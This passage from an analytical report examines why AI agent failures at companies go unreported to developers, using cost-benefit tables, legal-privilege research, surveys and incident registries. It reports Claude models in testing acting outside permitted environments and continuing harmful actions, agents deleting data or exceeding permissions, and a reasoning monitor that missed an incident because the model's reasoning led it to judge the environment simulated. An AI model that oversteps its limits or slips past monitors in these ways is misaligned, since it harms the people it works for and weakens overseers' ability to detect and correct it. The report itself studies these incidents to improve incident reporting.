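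The stored transcripts also let Anthropic correct its explanation. In July it had written that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. It later used the transcripts for an experiment that even a detailed complaint from an affected organisation would not have allowed. It restarted models from points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence they saw and watched whether they behaved differently. One model usually carried on with harmful actions even when the signs of a real environment were clearer. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task.

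Representative Greg Casar and 21 colleagues in Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask why it had taken so long and to request the logs and a timeline, among other things. Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter on 2 September. He pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months and that the review had started two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He wrote that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents".

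Casar's criticism is fair on the delay, since another company's announcement prompted the search. He also wrote in his letter that OpenAI had acknowledged in its report that an internal team observed its models' unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody escalated it. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, who was responsible for checking network logs, and how often internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environments over the past year.

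The comparison with customers' agents is limited because an intrusion into a stranger's systems leaves signs that a transcript search can look for, such as unexpected internet addresses. The freight company's deletion left no such sign. Reading a transcript can also mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, and the monitors missed one of the three main incidents because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

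Still, a developer that stores records can search them later. Once Anthropic learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for, it could search runs from months earlier. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a developer would have to ask its customers to search their own records.

The table sets the customers' cases beside the testing incidents.

| Case | Who noticed first | How the public learned | How the tool maker and developer heard |
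|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent at SaaStr, July 2025 | The founder | The founder's posts on X | Lemkin tagged Replit on X; the developer's route is unknown |
| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | Amazon, internally | Insiders told the Financial Times, about two months later | Amazon made Kiro; the model is not identified |
| Internal agent at Meta, March 2026 | Meta, internally | Press reports, which Meta confirmed | Meta ran the agent itself; the model is not identified |
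| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 at PocketOS, April 2026 | The founder | The founder's posts on X | ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment by 30 April; any earlier contact is unknown |
| Alleged agent at Mastiff, October 2026 (disputed) | Unknown | Sources told Aftonbladet | No agent or model identified |
| **Testing, not customer use:** four incidents with Claude models, the earliest in January 2026 | Anthropic, in stored transcripts | Anthropic's own statements, from 30 July 2026 | Anthropic was the developer and found them itself |

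## Why do customers keep quiet?

The founders of SaaStr and PocketOS publicly described their agents' failures, but most customers can deal with a failure privately. When the freight company's security team hears about the deleted table, it can send the developer a proper report or close the ticket. Closing the ticket will often be sensible for the company, even if nobody there has anything to hide.

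### The decision as an inequality

A company that considers only its own interests reports a failure if

**fix + credit + avoided penalty > investigation + liability + reputation + exposure**

The left side is what the company can expect to gain from reporting: a change to the model that prevents a repeat, a refund or service credit, and avoiding any penalty for staying silent. The right side is what it can expect to lose: staff time, extra legal liability, damage to its reputation, and harm from releasing confidential material. Each term is an amount multiplied by its probability and counts only the difference the report makes. The hours two colleagues spent retyping Tuesday's entries don't count, because the company would have spent them anyway.

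The figures below are illustrative.

| Term | Assumption for the freight company | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | A repeat would cost $20,000 and has a 10% chance of happening; the report adds a 20% chance that the developer prevents it | $400 |
| Credit | 10% chance of a $1,000 credit | $100 |
| Avoided penalty | No contract or law requires a report | $0 |
| **Total benefit** | | **$500** |
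| Investigation | 12 extra hours at $100 | $1,200 |
| Liability | 0.5% chance that the report adds $100,000 to a legal settlement | $500 |
| Reputation | 0.2% chance of losing a client worth $100,000 | $200 |
| Exposure | 0.4% chance of a $50,000 claim for breach of confidence | $200 |
| **Total cost** | | **$2,100** |

The company would spend $2,100 to gain $500, so it says nothing. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

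| Change | Benefit | Cost | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat would cost $200,000 | $4,100 | $2,100 | Yes |
| The company gives the agent a read-only password, and the chance of a repeat falls to 1% | $140 | $2,100 | No |
| The developer pays a certain credit of $2,000 | $2,400 | $2,100 | Yes |
| Silence carries a $25,000 penalty, with a 10% chance of discovery | $3,000 | $2,100 | Yes |
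| The same penalty, with a 1% chance of discovery | $750 | $2,100 | No |
| The report takes one hour | $500 | $1,000 | No |
| The report creates no liability | $500 | $1,600 | No |

In this example, eliminating the investigation cost would not be enough to make the company report, because the other costs would still total $900, more than the benefit. The company would report only if the liability cost disappeared too. The result depends on the numbers chosen, but a company that faces several separate costs may well stay silent even if one of them disappears.

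The read-only password is probably the most realistic change. It might take an hour to set up, and it removes nearly all of the company's reason to want a better model, though other customers are still exposed.

### Most of the benefit goes to other customers

Suppose 1,000 other companies use the same model for similar work and face the same risk. By the same calculation, the report is worth $400 to each of them, or $400,000 in total. The freight company would pay the whole cost of the report but receive about a thousandth of the value of the fix.

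The freight company may also be tempted to wait. If the failure is common, another customer will probably report it, and the company will get the fix without having to report anything itself. A rare failure is unlikely to affect the company again, so it has less reason to want a fix.

This may explain why, in a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security products, 85% supported mandatory disclosure of breaches, yet 53% admitted that they had withheld breach reporting for fear of backlash. A company can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to disclose before others do, though HiddenLayer calls this hypocrisy.

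The figures should be read with caution. HiddenLayer's press release does not specify from whom respondents withheld reports, and HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the same report, refers to more than 500 security professionals instead of 250. The release also covers security breaches, which are only some of the possible agent failures.

### Admissions and legal privilege

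A report to the developer is a written account of a mistake, and it could be used against the customer in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery. Suppose an error in a retyped record loses money for one of the freight company's clients, and the client sues. An email telling the developer that the agent had a live password it didn't need would be very useful to the client's lawyer.

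Attorney-client privilege can let a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyer from a legal opponent, and work-product immunity can protect material the company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. But the company can lose these protections by showing the protected material to an outsider, such as the developer.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how legal privilege affects companies after cyberattacks, based on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

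Several lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements, the company makes three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list is evidence that the company knew what to do. A good report to a developer could create the same problem, since it would probably mention the settings file and the password.

Business partners also ask for information after a breach, sometimes under a contract. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers commonly give partners short oral updates limited to facts, because written updates would not be privileged. If lawyers treat developers the same way, a developer might learn by phone that an agent deleted a table but would not get the agent's transcript.

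Lawyers disagree about how much a company has to fear. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* warns that an unprotected forensic report can become "a roadmap for plaintiffs". In its example, people suing the insurer Medibank over a 2022 breach sought reports by Deloitte and other outside firms. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, lawsuits after data breaches have increased dramatically since 2020, perhaps because a California privacy law lets people claim $100 to $750 each. If an agent exposed the data of 10,000 Californians and the law applied, the claims could total $1 million to $7.5 million. Both law firms have a commercial interest in companies taking the danger seriously.

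Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and that few of the lawsuits that are filed reach discovery. They think lawyers overrate secrecy, and they suggest that the emphasis on it helps specialist law firms keep control of the work. Their interviews can't show how common each practice is, but their objection applies strongly to the freight company. Its agent leaked nothing and its table was restored by lunch, so its liability cost is probably small. But a lawyer who approves the report gains nothing from a better model and may be blamed if the report turns up in court.

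### Insurers

A customer may also worry about its insurer. Cyber insurers pay for much of the response to an attack and would like to know what went wrong, but the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed almost never gave them final reports. The lawyers mainly cited the risk to privilege. Some also feared that an insurer would use the documents to refuse a claim or raise the premium.

An agent failure could cause both problems. If the freight company had told its insurer that no automated tool could change live data, the company's report to the developer would show that this was false. If the insurer obtained the report, it might refuse to pay for a later, larger loss.

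One insurer tried to ease part of this fear by reviewing the incident only after it had paid the claim, when the client no longer had to worry about a refusal. An underwriter told the researchers that clients and their lawyers were often still reluctant to share information, even though they could lose the policy's renewal by staying silent. A developer that promises not to hold a report against a customer might meet the same reluctance.

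### Confidential records under zero data retention

The freight company had a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement so that the developer would not keep text from its sessions. A useful report of a failure would include some of that text, with clients' details in it.

The terms for feedback make sending it a bigger step than it might seem. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps conversations sent through Claude Code's /feedback command, including code, for five years, about sixty times the standard 30 days for commercial customers. A separate page about its commercial products says Anthropic may also train models on chats and coding sessions that customers report. A bank that would never share a session on those terms might have shared it if Anthropic kept it for only a week.

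Anthropic also has a more limited option. After a user rates a session, Claude Code may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, the software removes access keys it recognises but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and doesn't train on it. Organisations with ZDR never see this request. For customers that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry, /feedback is off by default.

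Anthropic's *Zero data retention* explains that, for Claude Code organisations with ZDR, the company automatically disables features that require it to store prompts or responses. The /feedback command seems to fall under that rule. If so, an engineer couldn't use it even with a manager's permission. These defaults follow the customer's request, but they also mean that Anthropic's software shows the fewest requests for transcripts to the customers whose sessions Anthropic can't otherwise see.

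The freight company could remove the names before sending anything, or build a small test database with invented records and check whether the agent deletes a table there too. Either approach would protect its clients but add hours to the investigation. Delay is also a problem. Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, so a company whose lawyers take six weeks to approve a report may have nothing left to attach.

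### Blame inside the company

Many agent failures involve a human mistake. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on misconfigured access controls, and the freight company can likewise expect the developer to ask why the agent had write access to a live database. That is a fair question, but it discourages customers from reporting failures, especially if the developer puts its view in writing.

The question is more threatening to the engineer who left the address in the settings file. The inequality treats the company as one person, but the engineer takes a personal risk by speaking up, and most of the benefit goes to the company. The engineer may fear a reprimand. A more ordinary worry is that the security team will take the agent away from everyone, including colleagues who rely on it. If the table has already been restored, saying nothing can even seem considerate to those colleagues.

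A manager who hears about the deletion has different reasons to keep it from the lawyers. The manager may have argued for buying the agent and promised savings. Calling in lawyers also means losing control of the investigation. An investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that privilege "slows communications at every level", and they found that lawyers often asked the employees who knew the systems best to leave calls after answering questions. A manager who wants the billing job running by Friday might understandably not tell the lawyers.

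Offering the company a reward or lighter treatment might not help the engineer. If a developer offered the freight company a $2,000 credit, the engineer would still face the same awkward meeting. A similar difficulty arises in corporate crime. Angelucci and Han observe that schemes for companies that report their own offences often shield the employees involved too, but that schemes for employees who come forward themselves are rare.

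In a 2025 survey, 48% of cybersecurity leaders had not told their executives or board about a "material" incident in the past year. Of those who had kept an incident quiet, 86% had done so more than once. VikingCloud, a company that sells security and compliance services, published the survey, and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported it. VikingCloud's press release, *Nearly 80% of Cybersecurity Leaders Fear They Could Be the Target*, describes 200 respondents at director level or above in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland.

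It is unclear from VikingCloud's release whether the 48% refers to all 200 respondents or only to the 59% who reported a successful attack on their company that year, which would be 118 people. If it refers to all respondents, 96 of them kept a material incident quiet, a number equal to about four-fifths of those who reported a successful attack. That seems too high unless many respondents were counting failed attacks. If it refers only to those who reported a successful attack, it describes about 57 people.

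VikingCloud also did not define "material", as the lawyer Scott Kimpel pointed out to Cybersecurity Dive. Kimpel added that many companies' plans require staff to inform the board only in very limited circumstances, so some of those who kept quiet may have been following the rules. And 43% of the respondents were top executives, so it is unclear whom they had failed to tell. VikingCloud's *The 2025 Cyber Threat Landscape Report* (2025) gives a higher figure, 71%, for those who "might not" disclose a breach, but that is a much weaker admission.

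The survey is better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often they do. As reasons for not reporting, 44% cited financial or reputational harm if the incident became public or had regulatory consequences, and 40% cited a punitive response from leadership. Security leaders are senior, and their job includes reporting bad news, so if some of them fear punishment, an engineer who was careless with a settings file probably has more reason to.

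### The economics of self-reporting

Economists have a standard model of when people confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, imagine an authority that checks people for a harmful act. Someone who has committed the act can confess and pay a certain sanction *r*. Someone who stays silent faces a probability *p* that the authority will check, and then pays a larger sanction *s*. A person who cares only about the average outcome confesses if

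*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If the authority checks one company in ten and the penalty for a hidden offence is $25,000, a company that hides an offence pays $2,500 on average. It will therefore confess if confessing costs no more than that, so the authority can set *r*, the penalty for a confessed offence, at exactly $2,500. Companies then have as much reason as before to avoid the offence, but the authority no longer has to check the ones that confess. Kaplow and Shavell prove that, for any scheme with some checking and no confessions, a scheme with confessions can produce the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost, assuming that handling a confession costs nothing.

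The freight company's inequality has the same form, with *r* replaced by the $1,600 that a report costs the company, on balance, when there is no penalty for silence. With a $25,000 penalty, the company would report if the chance of discovery were at least 6.4%, since 6.4% of $25,000 is $1,600. At present there is no penalty, and under ZDR the developer has almost no chance of discovering the failure for itself, so *p* and *s* are both close to zero. The company would therefore report only if doing so cost it nothing on balance.

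Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why people stay silent in practice. Confessing may not reduce the penalty enough. People may underestimate the risk of staying silent or not realise what they have done, like a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. Or they may know that detection is unlikely. The freight company fits the last two, because it may not realise that the model could be at fault and it knows that the developer can't see the deletion.

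The model was designed for someone who harms others and answers to an authority. The freight company mostly harmed itself, and the developer is a supplier with no power to inspect or fine it. Kaplow and Shavell argue that their reasoning also applies to private contracts, and give the example of employers that treat workers who admit to pilfering more leniently than those they catch, but those employers are able to catch workers who don't confess.

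### Evidence from hidden cyberattacks

Companies' silence towards a supplier is hard to observe, but researchers can use share prices to study silence towards investors. The accounting researchers Amir, Levi and Livne describe such a study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). They examined 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. The companies disclosed 143 of the attacks themselves. In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider discovered the attack. The researchers classed the remaining 86 attacks as immaterial.

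Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after news of an attack that the company had disclosed, and by 3.56% after news of one it had hidden. The researchers conclude that companies disclose milder attacks and hide severe ones.

Investors might also have been punishing the concealment itself, so the researchers looked at other measures of severity. On a scale from 0 to 10, the hidden attacks averaged 4.92 and the disclosed ones 4.32. Companies' own damage estimates were about three times as high for hidden attacks, but only 32 of these cases had an estimate. Both differences are in the direction the researchers suggest, but neither reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence on severity is weaker than it would seem from share prices alone.

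They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a company discloses an attack. If investors suspect a hidden attack, they mark the shares down by the probability of an attack times the average damage of a hidden one. Once that markdown is as large as the loss from disclosure, the company has nothing to lose by disclosing. The researchers assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss companies are willing to disclose, which makes the largest loss twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing that by the average damage of a hidden attack, 3.56%, gives about 0.40. By this estimate, companies disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. The figure isn't the share of attacks that companies disclose.

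Developers exert much less pressure of this kind. A developer has no particular reason to suspect the freight company in any given week, and it couldn't mark down the company's share price if it did. The companies that disclosed attacks were also watched by more stock analysts, an average of 14 against 10 for those that hid attacks, whereas under ZDR no analyst at the developer is watching the freight company's agent.

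The researchers think fear of lawsuits is probably the real reason for most silence. Yet the companies that disclosed attacks were more often in high-tech industries, where lawsuits are more common. The researchers attribute this to the risk of a lawsuit also making it more expensive to be caught hiding something. Legal risk can therefore lead a company to disclose or to keep quiet, depending on how likely it thinks it is to be caught.

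### When customers do speak up

The inequality also helps explain why some customers do report faults. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, users sent Anthropic the examples it needed. The fault repeatedly interrupted their work, so they had a lot to gain from a fix. Complaining about a forgetful agent also takes little time and embarrasses nobody. Some people also report faults out of goodwill or professional pride, which the inequality leaves out.

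Large customers have more to gain from a fix. Suppose a bank runs the same agent in 50 teams, each with the freight company's risk. The fix is worth $20,000 to the bank. Even if its liability, reputation and exposure costs are ten times the freight company's, they come to $9,000, and a single investigation covers all 50 teams. The report is also more likely to lead to a fix, because the developer will listen more carefully to a large customer it could lose. The bank's lawyers may still object to reporting, but its technology staff can make a serious case for it.

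A small company can go public instead, as PocketOS did, and the attention gave its founder leverage that a support ticket wouldn't have. But this works best for a founder with a dramatic story and no reason to fear publicity, while a hospital that tried it would alarm its patients.

Some customers want to show that the failure was the developer's fault. If the freight company's client demanded compensation, the company might be eager to send the developer every log it had. The developer would then have evidence, but from a customer with a reason to play down its own mistakes.

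A clear legal duty can also change behaviour. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on undisclosed news of a cyberattack when state law clearly required them to report it. When disclosure depended more on their own judgement, they were inclined to trade on news they were withholding. The study concerns insider trading, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a legal duty would lead customers to report more agent failures. It does suggest that a vague duty would be less effective than a clear one.

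### Do developers want to be told?

A developer gains more from a report than any single customer does, because it can fix the fault for all of them and sell a better model. But it also has reasons not to want reports. Learning of a serious incident can start a legal deadline. A developer that knew about a fault and didn't fix it would be in a worse position in court than one that never knew. And a developer that collects transcripts becomes responsible for keeping them safe.

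Reports also cost money to read, which Kaplow and Shavell include in an extension of their model. Each confession saves the authority the cost of a possible check, but the authority must also process confessions from people it would never have checked. Suppose that a developer would otherwise investigate 1% of customers at $5,000 each, and that handling a report costs $200. Each report saves $50 in investigations and adds $198 in handling (99% of $200), a net loss of $148. The calculation leaves out what the developer learns about its model, which is the main reason for wanting reports. Because so many reports concern badly chosen permissions, a developer may doubt that it will learn much from the average one and decide not to encourage them.

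A developer's staff may have mixed motives too. An account manager who hears just before a contract renewal that an agent deleted a customer's table may prefer to apologise by phone rather than file a report, and an engineer with a model to release next week may not want another case to investigate.

A developer could have these reasons, but that doesn't show that any developer acts on them. Anthropic asks ordinary Claude Code users for transcripts by default, which would be strange if it wanted to avoid bad news. It doesn't ask ZDR customers, but an obvious innocent explanation is that they asked for privacy.

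## How much goes unreported?

Nobody has measured what share of agent failures in companies reaches the developer. Doing so would require knowing how many failures happened and how many of them customers reported. Developers could count the reports, but none appears to have published a total. The failures are harder to count because the evidence is scattered across customers' systems. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected cases of AI misbehaviour that users had posted on X, concludes that the extent of under-reporting is impossible to determine without developers' internal monitoring data. Developers lack most of that data for customers under zero data retention (ZDR).

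Surveys, public incident lists and studies of under-reporting in medicine still give a rough idea of how much could go missing.

### What the surveys counted

Surveys of companies produce the highest figures. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 65% of respondents to the survey that Token Security paid for reported at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. The share was 88% in a report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for governing agents, and 88.4% in AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). The full range runs from one in five organisations in NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) to 98% in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) and a VentureBeat survey described in *The agent security gap* fall in between.

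| Survey | Who paid or sponsored | Who answered | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | NeuralTrust | 160 security leaders, August to September 2025 | At least one "AI agent–related breach" | About 20% |
| *The agent security gap* | VentureBeat | 107 companies, June 2026 | A confirmed incident or a near miss | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security, which also helped write the questions | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | "AI agent-related incidents" | 65% |
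| WitnessAI | WitnessAI | 300 senior US executives, May to June 2026 | "AI-related security or operational incidents" that the organisation investigated | 86% |
| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 technology executives in the US and UK, December 2025 | A security or privacy incident "experienced or suspected" | 88% |
| AvePoint | AvePoint | 750 people responsible for data, security or AI programmes | At least one "security breach due to AI agents" | 88.4% |
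| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik, a data security company | Over 800 respondents | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |

Nearly all the sponsors sell products that protect companies from such problems. *Healthcare AI Agent Security Crisis* (2026), a secondary source, gives Gravitee's sample as 900, but the method note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* gives 750.

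More importantly, few of these figures measure agent failures specifically. Gravitee's 88% includes incidents that companies only suspected. "Security incident" also covers attacks. In AvePoint's survey, the second most common kind of breach, at 49.6%, was someone manipulating an agent with malicious or untrusted input. AvePoint also counted poor logging that delayed an investigation as a type of breach. WitnessAI asked about AI in general, and only 70% of its respondents used or were piloting agents, so at least 16% had investigated AI incidents at organisations with no agents that they knew of.

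The same wording also leaves out real agent failures. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the vendor Zenity paid for, found that 53% of organisations said their agents sometimes exceeded their permissions, but only 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. At least 6% had therefore seen an agent exceed its permissions without reporting a security incident. The freight company, whose agent deleted a table without any attacker involved, could truthfully answer "no" to a question about security incidents and "yes" to one about agent-related incidents. This difference may partly explain why the Cloud Security Alliance announced figures of 47% and 65% within a week of each other.

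A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. A survey of 2,527 decision-makers by the communications company Sinch, reported in *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, found that 74% of their companies had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch. Among companies with the most mature oversight, the share was 81%. Sinch says this is because these companies see failures sooner. They may also run more agents and so have more to withdraw, but either way a high figure can come from careful companies.

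All these percentages count organisations, so a company with fifty incidents counts the same as a company with one. If incidents happened at random and every company faced the same risk, the share of companies with none would be *e*^(−λ), where λ is the average number of incidents per company. If 65% of companies had at least one incident in a year, λ would be −ln(0.35), or about 1.05. If 88% did, λ would be about 2.1. The 23-point gap between the two surveys would therefore mean twice as many incidents. Real incidents probably cluster in companies that use agents heavily, which would push both averages higher.

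### What the public lists hold

The public lists are tiny by comparison. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a similar collection called AIAAIC. After duplicates were removed, the merged list had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor. It covers every kind of AI, including driver assistance and deepfake scams.

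*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's monitor requires an entry to record whether an agent acted. Anyone who wants to count agent failures has to sort the cases by hand, and the count depends on the definition they use.

| Collection | Cases examined or listed | Agent failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2022 to September 2026 | 487 agent-related records | 92 with no attacker, of which 87 caused actual harm |
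| Cyera, September 2023 to May 2026 | 7,246 public AI incidents | 188 in which an agent did damage with no attacker |
| METR | 44 documented cases | 44 in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention |

The last row comes from METR. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes honest mistakes, so it would leave out the freight company's deletion even if the company had made it public.

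The registry's count of 92, in the first row, covers the whole world over nearly five years. In the Token Security survey alone, 65% of 418 respondents, or about 272 people, reported an incident in a single year. Dividing 92 by 272 would not give a reporting rate, because the definitions differ too much and publishing an incident is different from reporting it to the developer. But even if three-quarters of those 272 people had misunderstood the question, the remaining 68 would come close to the registry's entire count.

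Reliance on news coverage explains much of the shortfall. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its data from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor therefore misses any agent failure that no journalist covers. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns of a similar gap in the AI Incident Database, which also relies on media reports.

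The monitor also includes news about surveys. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) covers a report that 32% of organisations surveyed had suffered breaches involving APIs. Because the report describes no specific incident, the monitor records all of these breaches as a single "hazard" and no incidents. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) is another entry based on a vendor's research.

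More of the public record comes from researchers looking for weaknesses than from companies that suffered failures. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 285 were vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those 285 involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts can be used to estimate how often agents fail.

One study measured how often companies report their own AI incidents, though to investors rather than developers. Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 public AI incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator and searched the companies' filings. The companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. All the incidents were already public, so secrecy can't explain the omissions. However, a company only has to tell investors about what matters to its finances, and most single AI incidents don't.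 Companies that only used a system had warned investors about that type of risk less often (24% of incidents) than companies that had supplied the system (58%).

### Following 1,000 failures

News of a failure can be lost at several points before it reaches the developer, and the losses multiply. This table uses invented percentages to show the arithmetic for 1,000 failures at customers who buy directly from the developer.

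| Step | Share that gets through | Failures left | Lost at this step | Reports if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the damage | 60% | 600 | 400 | 30 |
| Somebody traces it to the agent | 50% | 300 | 300 | 36 |
| Somebody escalates it | 30% | 90 | 210 | 60 |
| The company tells the developer | 20% | 18 | 72 | 90 |

The developer receives 18 reports, a reporting rate of 1.8%. If the customers had bought through a tool maker that passed on half of the reports it received, the developer would receive nine.

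None of the shares looks extreme on its own, but the result is sensitive to them. If each were ten percentage points higher, the developer would receive about 50 reports, and if each were ten points lower, it would receive four. The calculation therefore can't estimate the real rate, but it does show that a series of ordinary lapses is enough to leave most failures unreported.

Most failures are lost at the first step, noticing, because that step starts with the most failures. But the smallest share gets through the last step, telling the developer, so improving that step would add the most reports.

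Zero data retention (ZDR) makes the final step even more important, because the developer can't search the text for failures itself. Suppose the developer kept the text and its own searches found 10% of failures, regardless of what customers did. It would learn of about 116 of the 1,000 failures: 100 from its searches and 16 from customers' reports of the other 900. Under ZDR, it would learn of only the 18 that customers report. If customers' reluctance to share private text also cut the final share from 20% to 10%, it would receive only nine reports.

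Even if everyone at the last step cooperated fully, the developer would still not learn of 910 failures, because those never reached anyone who could report them. Surveys suggest that failures do get lost at the earlier steps, though they don't provide percentages for the table. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. In VentureBeat's survey, 47 of 74 companies whose agents shared credentials had an incident or near miss, compared with 9 of 22 companies that gave every agent its own identity. Shared credentials also make it harder to tell which agent did what, so the companies that used them may have missed more of their incidents than the others did.

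The table's least realistic assumption is that all failures are alike. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 failures are serious, and that 90% of these get past the first step, followed by 80%, 75% and 50% at the next three. The developer hears about 27 of them. If the shares for the 900 minor failures are 60%, 50%, 20% and 10%, it hears about roughly five. The reporting rate is then 27% for serious failures and 0.6% for minor ones. A developer reading these 32 reports would think that most agent failures are serious, although nine in ten are minor.

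### Estimating the total from two lists

Statisticians have a method for counting things that nobody has listed. Biologists use it for animals, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains: they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the whole population. This is capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

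*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups and *m* is the number that appear in both.

Suppose one list holds 60 agent incidents, another holds 40, and 8 are on both. The first list includes 20% of the incidents on the second (8 of 40), so it should include about 20% of all incidents. The estimated total is therefore 60 / 0.2 = 300. The two lists together hold 92 different incidents (by coincidence the same number as in the registry), so about 208 are on neither.

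The estimate is rough even in ideal conditions. Chapman's correction, a standard adjustment for small numbers, lowers it to 277, with a 95% interval of about 137 to 417. If two of the eight shared incidents were described so differently that nobody matched their reports, *m* would be 6 and the simple estimate would rise to 400. The two public entries on Meta's agent describe it in different ways, which shows how easily a match could be missed.

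The most serious problem is that the method assumes every incident is equally likely to be listed and the lists are independent. Public lists of AI incidents meet neither condition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. A story as widely read as the PocketOS deletion appears on every list, while the loss of a table that is restored within hours goes unlisted.

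Suppose that 1,000 incidents happened and the press covered 100. One list includes 60 of those 100 and the other independently includes 40. On average, 24 will be on both, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. This is the correct number of publicised incidents, but it leaves out the other 900, which had no chance of appearing on either list. The 300 in the earlier example is likewise an estimate of incidents that could have become public. The estimate can also be too high if the two lists specialise, for example one in start-ups and the other in hospitals, because few incidents will then be on both. But estimates from lists that share news sources will usually be too low.

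Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows that estimates of unrecorded actions can be badly wrong. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while the programs that forward log entries crashed and restarted. A separate ledger recorded every action, so the true total was known. On average, 6.8% of actions were in no log. Theodoro then estimated the total from two logs that had lost entries in the same outages. The 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

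Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of the system's final state, raised the success rate to 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 others that Theodoro had excluded because of technical faults. The record helped because a crash in the logging software doesn't affect it. In separate tests with simulated losses, the estimate could also fail without any sign in the output. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accidents, dropped a planned estimate by the same method, capture-recapture, because the lists to be compared had already been used to build the collection.

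A useful second list of agent failures would have to come from a source other than the news or customers' complaints. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate entries while building their registry, but they say the number of undisclosed events cannot be worked out from those duplicates. A list of backups that companies had restored would be more promising, because it would include the freight company's table whether or not anyone blamed the agent.

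### What medicine has measured

Doctors and hospitals have the same problem, and researchers have measured it by comparing voluntary reports with a thorough search of patients' records. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions never reached the official reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, 1,000 agent failures would produce about 60 reports, with a range from 20 to 180. The 18 reports in the invented chain fall just below that range.

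Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. In a group of studies from general practice, the median share unreported fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for serious ones. In hospital studies, it stayed at about 95% even for serious reactions. This is a reason to doubt the 27% assumed for serious agent failures in the earlier example.

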